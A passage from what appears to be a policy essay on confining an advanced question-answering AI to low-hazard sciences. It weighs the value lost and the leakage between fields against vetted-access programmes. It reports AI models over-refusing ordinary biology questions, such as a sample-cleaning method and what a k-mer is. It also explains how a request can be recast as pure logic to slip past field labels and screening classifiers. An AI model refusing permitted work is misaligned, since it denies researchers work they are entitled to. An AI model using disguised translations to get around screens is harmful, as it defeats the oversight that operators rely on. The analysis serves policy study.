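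The exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. The researchers also tested whether it could identify which mutations damage a protein, by checking whether it gave lower probabilities to the damaged versions. It did this about as well as leading models for bacterial and human proteins, but for proteins from viruses that infect humans, the researchers found no correlation between its probabilities and the damage.

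The model still performed well outside the excluded group. It set records at predicting the effects of mutations in the parts of human DNA that do not code for proteins, and another model that used its output did the same for mutations of unknown significance in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The exclusion can't have severely weakened the model in these other areas, but its exact effect there is unknown because Brixi and colleagues did not report a matching model trained with the viruses included.

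The loss covered harmless viruses in the excluded group as well as dangerous ones. Most viruses that infect plants are harmless to people, but a scientist who wants to protect cassava or tomatoes from them gets little help from Evo 2. Gene therapists are also affected, because they often deliver genes with modified viruses that infect human cells without causing disease.

According to a policy report summarised by BABL AI, people have already got around the safeguards in models such as Evo. The Arc Institute had made this easier by publishing Evo's parameters and training code. The operator of a question-answering AI could keep its model's parameters and code private.

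Evo 2's results are weaker evidence of what a superintelligent system could work out. Evo 2 learned statistical patterns in DNA and had little else to use where its training data contained no examples. A question-answering AI for structural biology would also have learned the chemistry of proteins, and GPT-6.2 already designs proteins partly by reasoning about how they fit together. Leaving viruses out of such a system's training would probably make it less accurate about them, but an operator shouldn't expect its accuracy to fall to chance, as Evo 2's did on some tasks.

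### How much would remain if binding and design were closed?

AlphaFold shows how valuable protein shapes can be on their own. Google DeepMind and its partners have released more than 200 million predicted structures for free, about a thousand times as many as AlphaFold learned from. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Their structures were also more likely to be unlike any already known. Some of that increase may not be due to AlphaFold, because laboratories that adopt new tools early may already be unusually productive. Still, the predictions don't seem to have made experiments redundant.

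Structures are also known for many new medicines or their targets. John Westbrook and Stephen Burley, who worked for the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of structures, studied the 210 new drugs that US regulators approved from 2010 to 2016. For 88 percent of them, the archive held a structure of the drug, its target or both. More than half of the relevant structures had been public for over ten years before the drug's approval.

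Structures may not have been responsible for all the drugs in the 88 percent figure. Chemists may have found some of them by trial and error, and researchers may have solved a structure because the drug already looked promising. The long gap before approval also shows how much work remains after the shape is known. Researchers must still find a molecule that binds, make it safe to swallow or inject, and test it in patients.

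An answerer that only found protein shapes would mostly duplicate what AlphaFold and its competitors already do for free. It could still help with proteins that change shape as they work, with large assemblies of many proteins, and with the floppy stretches that have no fixed shape, which make up perhaps a third of all human protein. Biologists would value this help highly. Drug companies could feed the new shapes into their existing design programs, so some medical benefit would remain even though the answerer never discussed drugs.

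Most of what a superintelligence could add to medicine would still be lost to the general public, because the hard problems lie in binding and design. Opening those tasks to vetted users would recover much of it, since relatively few organisations can make and test a new drug, and regulators already know most of them. Small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries would have the most trouble passing the vetting.

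Approved design projects could recover some of the rest. The operator could publish a fixed list, like the list of famous conjectures for a mathematical answerer, with entries such as a faster rubisco, an enzyme that digests plastic waste or a cheaper antivenom. The answerer would return one design for each project, and a laboratory would test it before release. Users could not steer the design towards another purpose or request anything not on the list, such as a treatment for a disease that appeared last month.

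## Do insights stay inside the field they came from?

Restricting the AI to low-hazard fields keeps hazardous answers from the public only if people can't work them out from the permitted ones. Two arguments suggest that they often can. First, people can rewrite questions from many sciences as pure mathematics, so an AI limited to mathematics could end up answering questions about engineering or chemistry without anyone noticing. Second, scientific ideas have regularly moved from one field to another after publication.

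### Rewriting a map as logic

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into one standard problem, called satisfiability. A satisfiability problem asks whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Leonid Levin independently found essentially the same result, now known as the Cook–Levin theorem.

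Suppose someone wants to colour a map of Portugal, Spain and France in red and blue, so that countries with a shared border have different colours. Spain borders both of the others, but Portugal and France do not touch. The translation works like this:

1. Give each country a variable, P, S or F. "True" means red and "false" means blue.
2. Portugal and Spain must differ, so at least one of them is red and at least one is blue. In logic, this is "P or S" together with "not P or not S".
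3. Write the same two conditions for Spain and France.
4. Require all four conditions at once.

With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the formula is

(P ∨ S) ∧ (¬P ∨ ¬S) ∧ (S ∨ F) ∧ (¬S ∨ ¬F).

Two of the eight possible choices of values make it true. In one, S is true and the others are false, which means Spain is red and its two neighbours are blue. The other swaps the colours.

The formula doesn't mention countries, and it would be the same if P, S and F were dinner guests, "true" and "false" were two tables, and S had quarrelled with both of the others. Neither an answerer nor a screening classifier that received only the formula could determine whether the problem was about colouring a map or seating guests. The label "mathematics" therefore doesn't determine what an answer is about.

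The general translation works on the program that checks solutions. Each step of that program changes the computer's memory according to fixed rules. The translator makes a table with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell, and assigns variables to every entry. It then requires the top row to contain the problem, with blanks where the solution goes. Each later row must follow from the one above, and the bottom row must show that the solution is correct. Any values that satisfy all these conditions fill in the blanks with a working solution. If the check takes 1,000 steps, it can use at most about 1,000 cells, so the table has about a million entries. A computer could write the resulting formula in moments, though it would be too long for anyone to read.

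Engineers routinely translate practical problems into logical formulas. Chip designers use satisfiability solvers to check whether any input could make a circuit misbehave, and some software installers use them to find compatible versions of programs. An operator therefore can't treat a long formula with no obvious meaning as a sign of bad intent.

Fields also overlap without deliberate disguise. *Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) gives the example of estimating a changing quantity from a series of imperfect measurements. Control engineers call one way of doing this a Kalman filter, researchers who study how drugs move through the body call it Bayesian forecasting, and geoscientists call it data assimilation. Kulikowski also gave a free, general-purpose solver a problem that a specialised drug-dosing program solves, and the solver reproduced the program's output. An operator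 who allowed questions about statistics but not pharmacology would still have allowed that calculation.

### What the translation needs

A defender of confinement can reply that translating a problem gets it past the field label only if someone can first write the problem down completely. For the map, that description consisted of two borders and two colours. A chemist who wants to know whether a new molecule will damage the liver would need a program that could check the answer. No such program exists, because nobody has a complete description of a liver, so the chemist has to run experiments. Translation doesn't supply the missing facts, and the same gap would stop anyone from using a mathematical answerer to design a pathogen.

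This reply is much weaker where a complete description already exists. Standards agencies publish their ciphers in full, and a computer program is its own complete description. Factoring a number can be stated in one line: find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. Someone who wanted to break codes or find flaws in software could therefore translate the question exactly.

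Translating a problem also doesn't make it easier. If P and NP are different, no method can solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Even a superintelligent answerer might be unable to solve a formula that describes a strong cipher, though nobody has proved that any cipher in use is that strong.

An operator could block most translations by accepting only short conjectures that mathematicians already recognise as open problems. A length limit would keep out formulas with a million entries, but not a request to factor an RSA key, which would fit easily on a page. The recognition requirement would exclude that request, because nobody has published a particular bank's key as a conjecture.

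Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of problems that would suit this rule well. He died in 1996, so none of them can be a disguised request about a system built since then. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a public list of them that the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains. In August 2026, the list contained 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

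Even this list would need some preparation. Erdős stated some problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A proof checker also needs every statement to be written in formal logic. In May, a Google DeepMind team tried its AI on only the 353 open problems from the list that people had already formalised, and the AI solved nine. Specialists would still have to confirm that each formal version matched the original, but they could do this for a few hundred short statements.

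An answerer that solved ten Erdős problems a day would finish Bloom's list in about two months. If the operator is willing to accept that limit, the rule is a good defence against disguised questions, but it doesn't prevent the proof of a genuine problem from turning out to be useful in another field.

### How far is research from its uses?

In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured how far scientific papers are from practical inventions. A paper cited by a patent is one step away, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers, they found that 80 percent of papers with at least one citation led forward to a patent through a chain of citations. Most of these papers were two to four steps away. Mathematics was among the most distant subjects, while nanotechnology and computer hardware were among the closest.

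The distance between mathematics and practical use supports opening it first, because turning a theorem into a product or a weapon usually takes several further pieces of work. But 80 percent of cited papers connect to some invention, so an operator can't expect even a distant field's results to all stay unused.

Citations are a rough guide to how ideas travel, and they can overstate or understate the movement. Authors often cite work that they did not use. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, had a language model examine citations between papers on different topics, and it rejected about 91 percent of them as evidence that an idea had crossed over. Mostly, the newer paper mentioned the older one only as background. If every citation had about a 9 percent chance of carrying an idea, a chain of two would carry one less than 1 percent of the time, though a well-known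 paper may have thousands of chains leading from it.

Citations can also miss a real connection. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along straight lines through it. This is the mathematical problem behind the CT scanner, which builds a picture of the inside of the body from X-rays. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, worked out his own solution decades after Radon, and learned of Radon's paper only years later.

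*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) analysed which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, to study how scientists combine earlier work. It classed a pair of journals as novel if they appeared together less often than chance would produce.

Most science was very conventional. In the 1990s, the typical pairing was rarer than chance in only 2.67 percent of papers. But the papers most likely to be highly cited added a few novel pairings to a largely conventional list. About 9.1 percent of them were among the most cited 5 percent of all papers, nearly twice the average rate. Only 2 percent of papers with neither a strongly conventional core nor any novel pairings were cited that often.

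These results suggest that insights from distant fields are uncommon but unusually influential. An operator who checked a random sample of an answerer's results and found few with uses in other fields could still miss the most important ones. However, citations measure scientists' interest, not practical benefit or harm.

Uzzi and colleagues also found that only 40 percent of the journal pairs from different disciplines were novel. The rest appeared together at least as often as chance would predict, so ideas already pass routinely between many disciplines. An operator's list of open and closed fields would separate fields that exchange ideas in this way. Structural biologists and virologists, for example, read many of the same journals.

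### Can AI shorten the distance?

Sometimes a discovery needs only someone who has read the literature of two fields. In 1986 Don Swanson, an American information scientist, noticed that fish oil seemed to improve several blood features that are abnormal in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Researchers had published both sets of findings, but those studying fish oil and those studying Raynaud's hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit.

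Language models can now do this kind of reading on a large scale. Jung and colleagues collected 1,300 research problems from 26 fields. Scientists had solved each one partly with an idea from a paper on another topic. In one case, an idea from statistical physics helped solve a problem that led to diffusion models, the method behind many AI image generators. For each problem, the software had to find the useful paper among 151 candidates, most of which looked relevant but would not have helped.

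The best of eleven ordinary search tools put the right paper in its top ten for 26 percent of the problems. Choosing at random would have succeeded about 7 percent of the time. A large language model that compared the candidates reached 81 percent.

That test may overstate the language model's ability, because scientists had already made all these connections and the model could have read about them in training. Kulikowski's experiment is closer to real discovery. He had a language model rewrite 501 papers without technical vocabulary or method names, describing only what each one calculated. He then used a simple text search to find matching calculations in different fields. Excluding pairs that Kulikowski had planted, AI judges accepted 8 of the 30 best matches as genuine, and none of 30 random pairs.

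Eight out of 30 is a modest success rate, but the method is very cheap. It needs only one request per paper to a small commercial model, so a hostile group could afford it as easily as a university could. The small model did better than a leading one because its less precise descriptions matched more often.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), an OpenAI report on its own model, describes the same ability in everyday research. It says GPT-5 searches for concepts instead of particular words, and so overcomes "barriers of language between scientific disciplines".

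It is less clear whether scientists as a whole have begun to cross fields more often. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) studied more than a million papers published between 2004 and 2024, and called a paper creative if it was both novel and highly cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity. The gains in combining existing knowledge were largest where scientists applied an existing AI tool to a problem in their own field. The study doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since adventurous scientists may adopt new tools sooner.

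Scientists who write with language models also seem to read more widely. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* that scientists who adopted the models became 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and cited slightly newer and less famous work. Their data end in June 2024, and they leave open whether these scientists also cross disciplines more often.

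*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that AI has narrowed the range of subjects scientists study. Across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But their work was concentrated in areas that already had plenty of data, and it led to less follow-up research.

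These findings are compatible, because each scientist can read more widely while many of them crowd into the same few subjects. But studies of scientists' habits are weak evidence about what a reader could find by deliberately searching for uses of one new result. The retrieval tests are better evidence, and they suggest that AI already makes some distant connections much easier to find.

OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture by applying algebraic number theory to an elementary geometry question, which shows that AI can connect separate fields by itself. These two fields may be closer than they look, however. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Noga Alon observes that geometry problems of this kind are closely connected to deep questions in number theory.

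Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers. This is evidence against closing a few branches of mathematics and leaving the rest open. It isn't evidence that theorems quickly reach biology, because all of this work stayed within mathematics. The first conjecture came from the kind of recognised list that would keep out disguised questions, yet its disproof still produced methods that people could use elsewhere.

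### How much difference would a leak make?

The invented example with three fields, in which the two open fields kept 15 of 75 units of value, assumed that closing the life sciences removed all their value and all their hazard. Now suppose that a share λ of the life sciences' value and hazard reaches people anyway, through results in the open fields. Then

value kept = 15 + 60λ,

expected hazardous results = 0.6 + 10λ.

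| Share that leaks | Value kept (of 75) | Expected hazardous results | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 percent | 15.6 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 5 percent | 18 | 1.1 | 67% |
| 10 percent | 21 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 30 percent | 33 | 3.6 | 97% |

If a tenth leaks, the value kept rises from 15 to 21, or 40 percent, while the expected number of hazardous results rises by 167 percent. The hazard grows faster because the life sciences account for 94 percent of the hazard in the example but only 80 percent of the value. A 6 percent leak would add as much hazard as the two open fields produce themselves.

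Nobody has measured λ for any pair of fields, and we can't infer it from citation distances, which show that two fields are connected but not how much insight passes between them. It is probably far below 10 percent between pure mathematics and virology, since a theorem contains no facts about viruses. It could easily be higher between structural biology and virology. An operator who opened one branch of structural biology should therefore worry much more about leaks than one who opened only number theory, at least for disease.

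### Can the benefits travel without the hazards?

Supporters of confinement rely on conflicting assumptions if they claim both that an AI confined to mathematics will speed up medicine and that it can't help anyone build a weapon. The first claim assumes that mathematical insights spread to other fields, and the second assumes that they don't.

History gives plenty of reason to expect both kinds of spillover together. In 1909 Fritz Haber, a German chemist, showed how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser from this process now helps feed nearly half the world's people. During the First World War, when a British blockade cut off nitrate imports from Chile, German factories used the same process to make explosives. Early climate modelling and nuclear weapons research also used the same numerical methods.

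But benefit and hazard may leak at different rates. A better statistical method could make every clinical trial cheaper while giving very little help to someone who wants to spread disease. Many of the worst hazards in biology lie in specific details, which Bostrom calls data hazards, and a general theorem is less likely to yield these than to yield a broadly useful method. If a tenth of the life sciences' value leaked but only a hundredth of their hazard, the operator would keep 21 units of value, and the chance of a hazardous result would be 50 percent instead of 80 percent.

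That possibility makes the dilemma less severe for mathematics and medicine, but it helps little with mathematics and encryption, where a theorem may supply nearly everything an attacker needs.

Supporters can also argue that defenders will usually use a spillover before attackers do. Defenders have more people, money and laboratories, and can openly ask colleagues for help. Uzzi and colleagues found that 49.7 percent of papers by three or more authors contained novel combinations, compared with about 36 percent of papers by a single author. A small group that must work in secret loses some of this advantage, although AI could replace some of the missing colleagues. The researchers who broke SIKE with an old theorem were defenders, and they published before anyone relied on SIKE.

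Defenders don't always learn of a dangerous discovery before attackers do. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, discovered the nerve agent tabun. The German army took over the work and kept it secret, and the Allies learned of its stockpiles only in 1945. Germany never used tabun in battle, but the Allies would have had no specific defence if it had.

Learning of a danger first may not be enough to prevent harm either. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows, but many organisations did not install it. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

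The example with three fields shows how much a head start could help defenders. Suppose again that a tenth of the life sciences' hazard leaks, adding one expected hazardous result. If defenders neutralise half of these leaks in time, the chance of at least one hazardous result falls from 80 to 67 percent. If they neutralise nine-tenths, it falls to 50 percent. Even a perfect defence against leaks would leave the 45 percent chance from the open fields.

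An operator could hold back each result while specialists looked for dangerous uses, with search methods like those tested by Jung and colleagues and by Kulikowski. At Kulikowski's success rate, specialists would have to examine about four suggested connections for each genuine one, which seems practical for important theorems. Even if the search found 81 percent of dangerous connections, the language model's score on known ones, and defenders dealt with every one it found, the chance of a hazardous result would be about 55 percent. The real figure would probably be higher, because finding an unknown use is harder than recognising a known one, and removing a danger is harder than finding it.

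The defenders' lead therefore depends more on the operator's release policy than on the field. If the operator gives defenders the result early, the time they need depends on what the spillover threatens. A company might repair one program in days, but judging by WannaCry, users may need many months to install the repair. A new vaccine could take even longer.

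## How much value would be forgone?

An operator who bars the AI from the life sciences keeps it from helping to develop cures as well as weapons. How much value is lost depends on what the operator would otherwise have done.

In the invented three-field example, mathematics and climate science supply 15 of the 75 units of value, and the life sciences supply 60. Suppose that screening each life-science answer would wrongly block a fifth of the value and miss a tenth of the hazardous answers. Suppose also that limiting life-science questions to vetted users would leave 70 percent of the value and 5 percent of the hazard.

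| Policy for the life sciences | Total value | Expected hazardous answers | Value forgone by closing them instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 75 | 10.6 | 60 |
| Judge each answer | 63 | 1.6 | 48 |
| Answer vetted users only | 57 | 1.1 | 42 |
| Close the field | 15 | 0.6 | – |
| Build no answerer at all | 0 | 0 | None (a gain of 15) |

Trusted access is a strong alternative to confinement because it adds 42 units of value and only half an expected hazardous answer. Answering everyone would add only 18 more units, along with another 9.5 expected hazardous answers. An operator who thinks a single hazardous answer could kill millions might still prefer confinement to trusted access.

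People also have other tools, which shrinks the loss. Mythos 5.1, the version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for vetted users, designed proteins to bind 12 targets. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, nearly half of them did so in the laboratory, while 10 to 15 percent is typical. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, a laboratory has to test about 23 designs at a success rate of 12.5 percent and five at 50 percent. The 18 extra tests are a small part of the cost of a drug. Tighter binding may matter more, because it can allow lower doses. On three of the targets, Mythos 5.1's designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in earlier design competitions.

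### What is a longer life worth?

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated what Americans had gained by living longer. Murphy and Topel base their values on what people will pay for better health. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists use such figures to work out v(t), the value of a year of life at age t. In simplified form, a medical advance is then worth this much to a person aged a:

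gain = Σ ΔS(t) × v(t) / (1 + r)^(t − a).

Here ΔS(t) is the increase in the person's chance of being alive at age t, and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. The national total is the sum of the gains to everyone alive and everyone yet to be born.

By this method, longer lives added about $3.2 trillion a year to American wealth between 1970 and 2000, roughly half of average annual output. If cancer deaths fell by a further 1 percent, Americans alive today and those born later would together gain almost $500 billion, and an equal fall in deaths from heart disease would bring about as much.

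Nobody receives these sums in cash, and treatment costs money too. Over those thirty years, the capitalised cost of medical care grew by about $34 trillion, while the gain from longer lives was about $95 trillion. The method also undervalues diseases of the poor, because families with little money can't pay much to avoid a risk. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, but it would look like a minor problem if willingness to pay were the only measure.

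### What does research in general return?

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, looked at the whole economy. Suppose a country stopped all research for a year. It would save one year's research budget, but its output would be lower in every later year because a year of progress would be missing. The Jones and Summers method therefore gives

benefit per dollar = (g / r) / s,

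where g is the yearly growth in output per person, r is the discount rate and s is the share of output spent on research. With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and research at 2.7 percent of output, each dollar returns about $13. If the benefits took ten years to arrive, the figure would fall to about $8.

Jones and Summers also adjust for the new equipment that inventions require, for health gains that output doesn't measure, and for benefits to other countries. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, gives their range as $4 to $20 per dollar.

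This is an average over all research, so it can't be used to compare mathematics with medicine. Extra research may also return less than the average if scientists make the easier discoveries first. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, adapted the method to estimate what a little more research spending would achieve. It reported that some ways of speeding up innovation would probably be good uses of its money, but it was "relatively skeptical" that doing so should be society's main priority.

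Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6 percent of work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by 14.4 percent, which would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent. He based these assumptions on studies of systems much weaker than those of 2026. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make economies grow ten times as fast. Much of that growth would come from AI doing the work itself, so an operator would forgo it by building a system that only answers questions, whichever fields the system covers.

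### Medicine against the open fields

The table below compares the value of some plausible achievements in the United States. The size of each achievement is a guess. The values for medicine come from Murphy and Topel's estimates. The other values are the yearly benefit times 20, because a permanent benefit is worth 20 times its yearly amount at a discount rate of 5 percent. They count each life saved as $10 million.

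| Achievement | Benefit per year | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths fall by 10 percent | – | $5 trillion |
| Heart disease deaths fall by 10 percent | – | $5 trillion |
| Temperature forecasts become 50 percent more accurate, saving 2,200 lives a year | $22 billion | $0.4 trillion |
| Hurricane forecasts improve as much again as they have since 2007, with two landfalls a year | $10 billion | $0.2 trillion |
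| Verified software prevents ten failures a year on the scale of CrowdStrike's | $54 billion | $1.1 trillion |

Medicine comes to $10 trillion and the open fields to about $1.7 trillion. The guess of 10 percent hardly affects the ranking, since a fall of less than 2 percent in deaths from the two diseases would be worth as much as the last three rows together. The medical figures are also in early-2000s prices, so they would be higher in today's money.

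Two possible benefits could overturn the ranking. The first is better knowledge of future warming, which Hope values at about $10 trillion. That would match the medical total, though the estimate covers the whole world and assumes that governments act on the knowledge. The second is faster growth. If mathematics improved engineering and computing enough to raise US output permanently by 1 percent, or about $300 billion a year, the gain would be worth $6 trillion. That would be a large gain from theorems and algorithms, given that AlphaEvolve's savings at Google are worth only a tiny fraction of 1 percent of national output.

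### Could limited systems deliver most of the benefits?

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he later expanded, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people should not build AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than humans all at once. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI. He wants developers to build powerful, trustworthy tools instead. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he presents keeping AI as a human tool as the way to get "all of the benefits without the risks".

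Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published an essay in 2024 on what powerful AI could achieve. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his view that biology is probably the science in which progress could most improve people's lives. Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, according to extracts in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a page of notes on the essay. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year.

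Aguirre and Amodei disagree less than they seem to about confinement by field. Aguirre wants to limit how independent and how general a system is, so he would accept a cancer-research tool that people direct. His argument supports building a question-answering AI, but it gives no reason to think that one closed to medicine would keep most of the benefits. The evidence favours Amodei's view of where the gains lie. He has a commercial interest in high hopes for AI, but Murphy and Topel had none when they put such large values on fewer deaths from cancer and heart disease.

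His timetable is more doubtful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual time from finding a drug target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, five of them before the first human trial. Even if the answerer eliminated those five years, seven would remain, so a programme of 5 to 10 years would have time for at most one full round of trials. Any discovery that depended on the results would have to wait for the next round.

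Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. A standard rule for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. Better drugs really would shorten the search for a benefit. They would do less for safety, because doctors who want to be 95 percent confident that a serious side effect strikes fewer than one patient in 1,000 must still treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case.

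Lowering the failure rate of drug trials is more promising. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If a question-answering AI could pick candidates well enough to raise the success rate from 10 to 30 percent, the same number of trials would yield three times as many medicines.

There is little direct evidence yet. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that no drug entirely discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3, the large final trials. Drug development takes so long that we would expect roughly this even if the AI were very good.

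COVID-19 vaccines show how delays after discovery add up. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. At the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. A superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days in January 2020, though it might have saved years of the earlier research that made such a quick design possible.

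Reducing deaths from some diseases no longer requires new discoveries. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although existing drugs can cure most cases, because many patients are never diagnosed or can't get the full course of treatment. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued more generally in 2017 that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however fast everything else improves.

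These obstacles lower the value of an unrestricted answerer, and so the value forgone by restricting one. They probably reduce the benefit from medicine more than from mathematics, since programmers can use a new algorithm the day they read it. But the medical benefit is much larger to begin with. In the comparison above, trials, factories and politics would have to eliminate about 83 percent of it before it fell to the level of the open fields, even if the open fields lost nothing. Climate science would also lose a good deal of its benefit, because governments may not act on a better forecast.

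### How does trusted access work in 2026?

Trusted access could recover much of this value, and leading AI companies are now trying it in biology and cybersecurity.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals who verify their identity, and teams of defenders | Fewer restrictions, with a special model at the highest tiers |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose research fits their stated mission | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
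| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing research of clear public benefit in secure systems | A specialised life-sciences model |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Professionals doing defensive security work | Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards, and later Mythos |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals, with US organisations first | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research |

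Cybersecurity is the more open of the two fields. OpenAI started its programme in February with automated identity checks, and later offered higher tiers to people who give more proof that they are defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). OpenAI states in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that these abilities should reach defenders broadly but that access should "scale with trust". Since September, Anthropic has also let unvetted Fable users search for software flaws, but not build attacks that exploit them.

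OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research to organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to describe what they will use the models for. Vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching can all qualify. The organisation must also have ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person in charge of that risk. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. A drug company already has staff for this paperwork, but a university group of five people probably doesn't, unless its university handles it for them.

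The documented delays lasted months. GPT-Rosalind opened to US companies in April. Eligible organisations elsewhere could use a preview from June (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*), and the full release came in September. Scientists using Anthropic's models waited longer and got less. In August, when Anthropic offered laboratories up to $50,000 in credits per project, researchers in biology and chemistry could spend them only on its weaker Opus models, and the first participants had only just joined its life-sciences programme. Neither OpenAI's application form nor Anthropic's September announcement gives an approval rate or a typical waiting time, so it is hard to know how many legitimate scientists still lack access.

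Researchers outside these programmes have documented some odd refusals. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Constantinides and Quick asked models about a method that strips human DNA from patients' samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 answered, as did four models whose parameters are public. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored Opus 5's answer at 75 percent and the best two public models' answers at 85 percent, one of which cost five cents. Claude had also refused to explain what a k-mer is (a stretch of DNA of a fixed length) the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

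That was one question with one marker, so it can't establish a false-refusal rate. But other users had similar trouble. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests triggered the safeguards during the summer and that some sessions stopped mid-task. OpenAI acknowledges on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

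Vetting can also let the wrong people in. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published in September, in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A credential check alone might have admitted these scientists. For this reason, OpenAI's terms cover projects and internal controls as well as identity, and an operator would have to keep monitoring users after admitting them.

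### What would a ten-year wait cost?

An operator might close the life sciences now and open them once the safeguards improve. Anthropic did a small version of this when it blocked almost all biology in June and reopened the everyday part in August. If a field would have produced a steady benefit for ever, a wait of T years loses this share of its present value:

share lost = 1 − (1 + r)^(−T).

At a discount rate of 5 percent, a ten-year wait loses 39 percent of a benefit's present value. For the $10 trillion of medical benefit, that is $3.9 trillion, whereas permanent closure would lose the full $10 trillion. The wait loses 26 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent, and about 9 percent at 1 percent.

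The formula assumes that nobody else would ever make the discoveries. If human scientists would have found the same treatments in 30 years, the answerer adds only the benefit of having them during those 30 years. Permanent closure then costs less, about $7.7 trillion. The ten-year wait still costs $3.9 trillion, which is now about half of the value the answerer could have added.

Discounting also obscures who is harmed by a delay. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year worldwide. If an answerer could have cut that by a tenth from the start, waiting ten years to open the field would mean nearly 10 million more deaths from cancer, and opening it later would not help those people. Trials would delay the benefit under either policy, so the deaths would come later than this estimate implies, but their number would be about the same.

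Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the disaster it might prevent. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Allowing for inflation between the two studies, a ten-year wait would pay for itself if it removed roughly a one-in-three chance of another pandemic that costly. For a pandemic ten times as costly, removing a one-in-thirty chance would be enough. The case for waiting therefore depends on the worst disasters, and nobody has good estimates of how likely those are.

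### What if competitors answer everything?

If a rival offers an equally capable system with no restrictions, people can ask it the questions that the confinement rules out. The confinement then costs the world nothing, but it also provides no protection.

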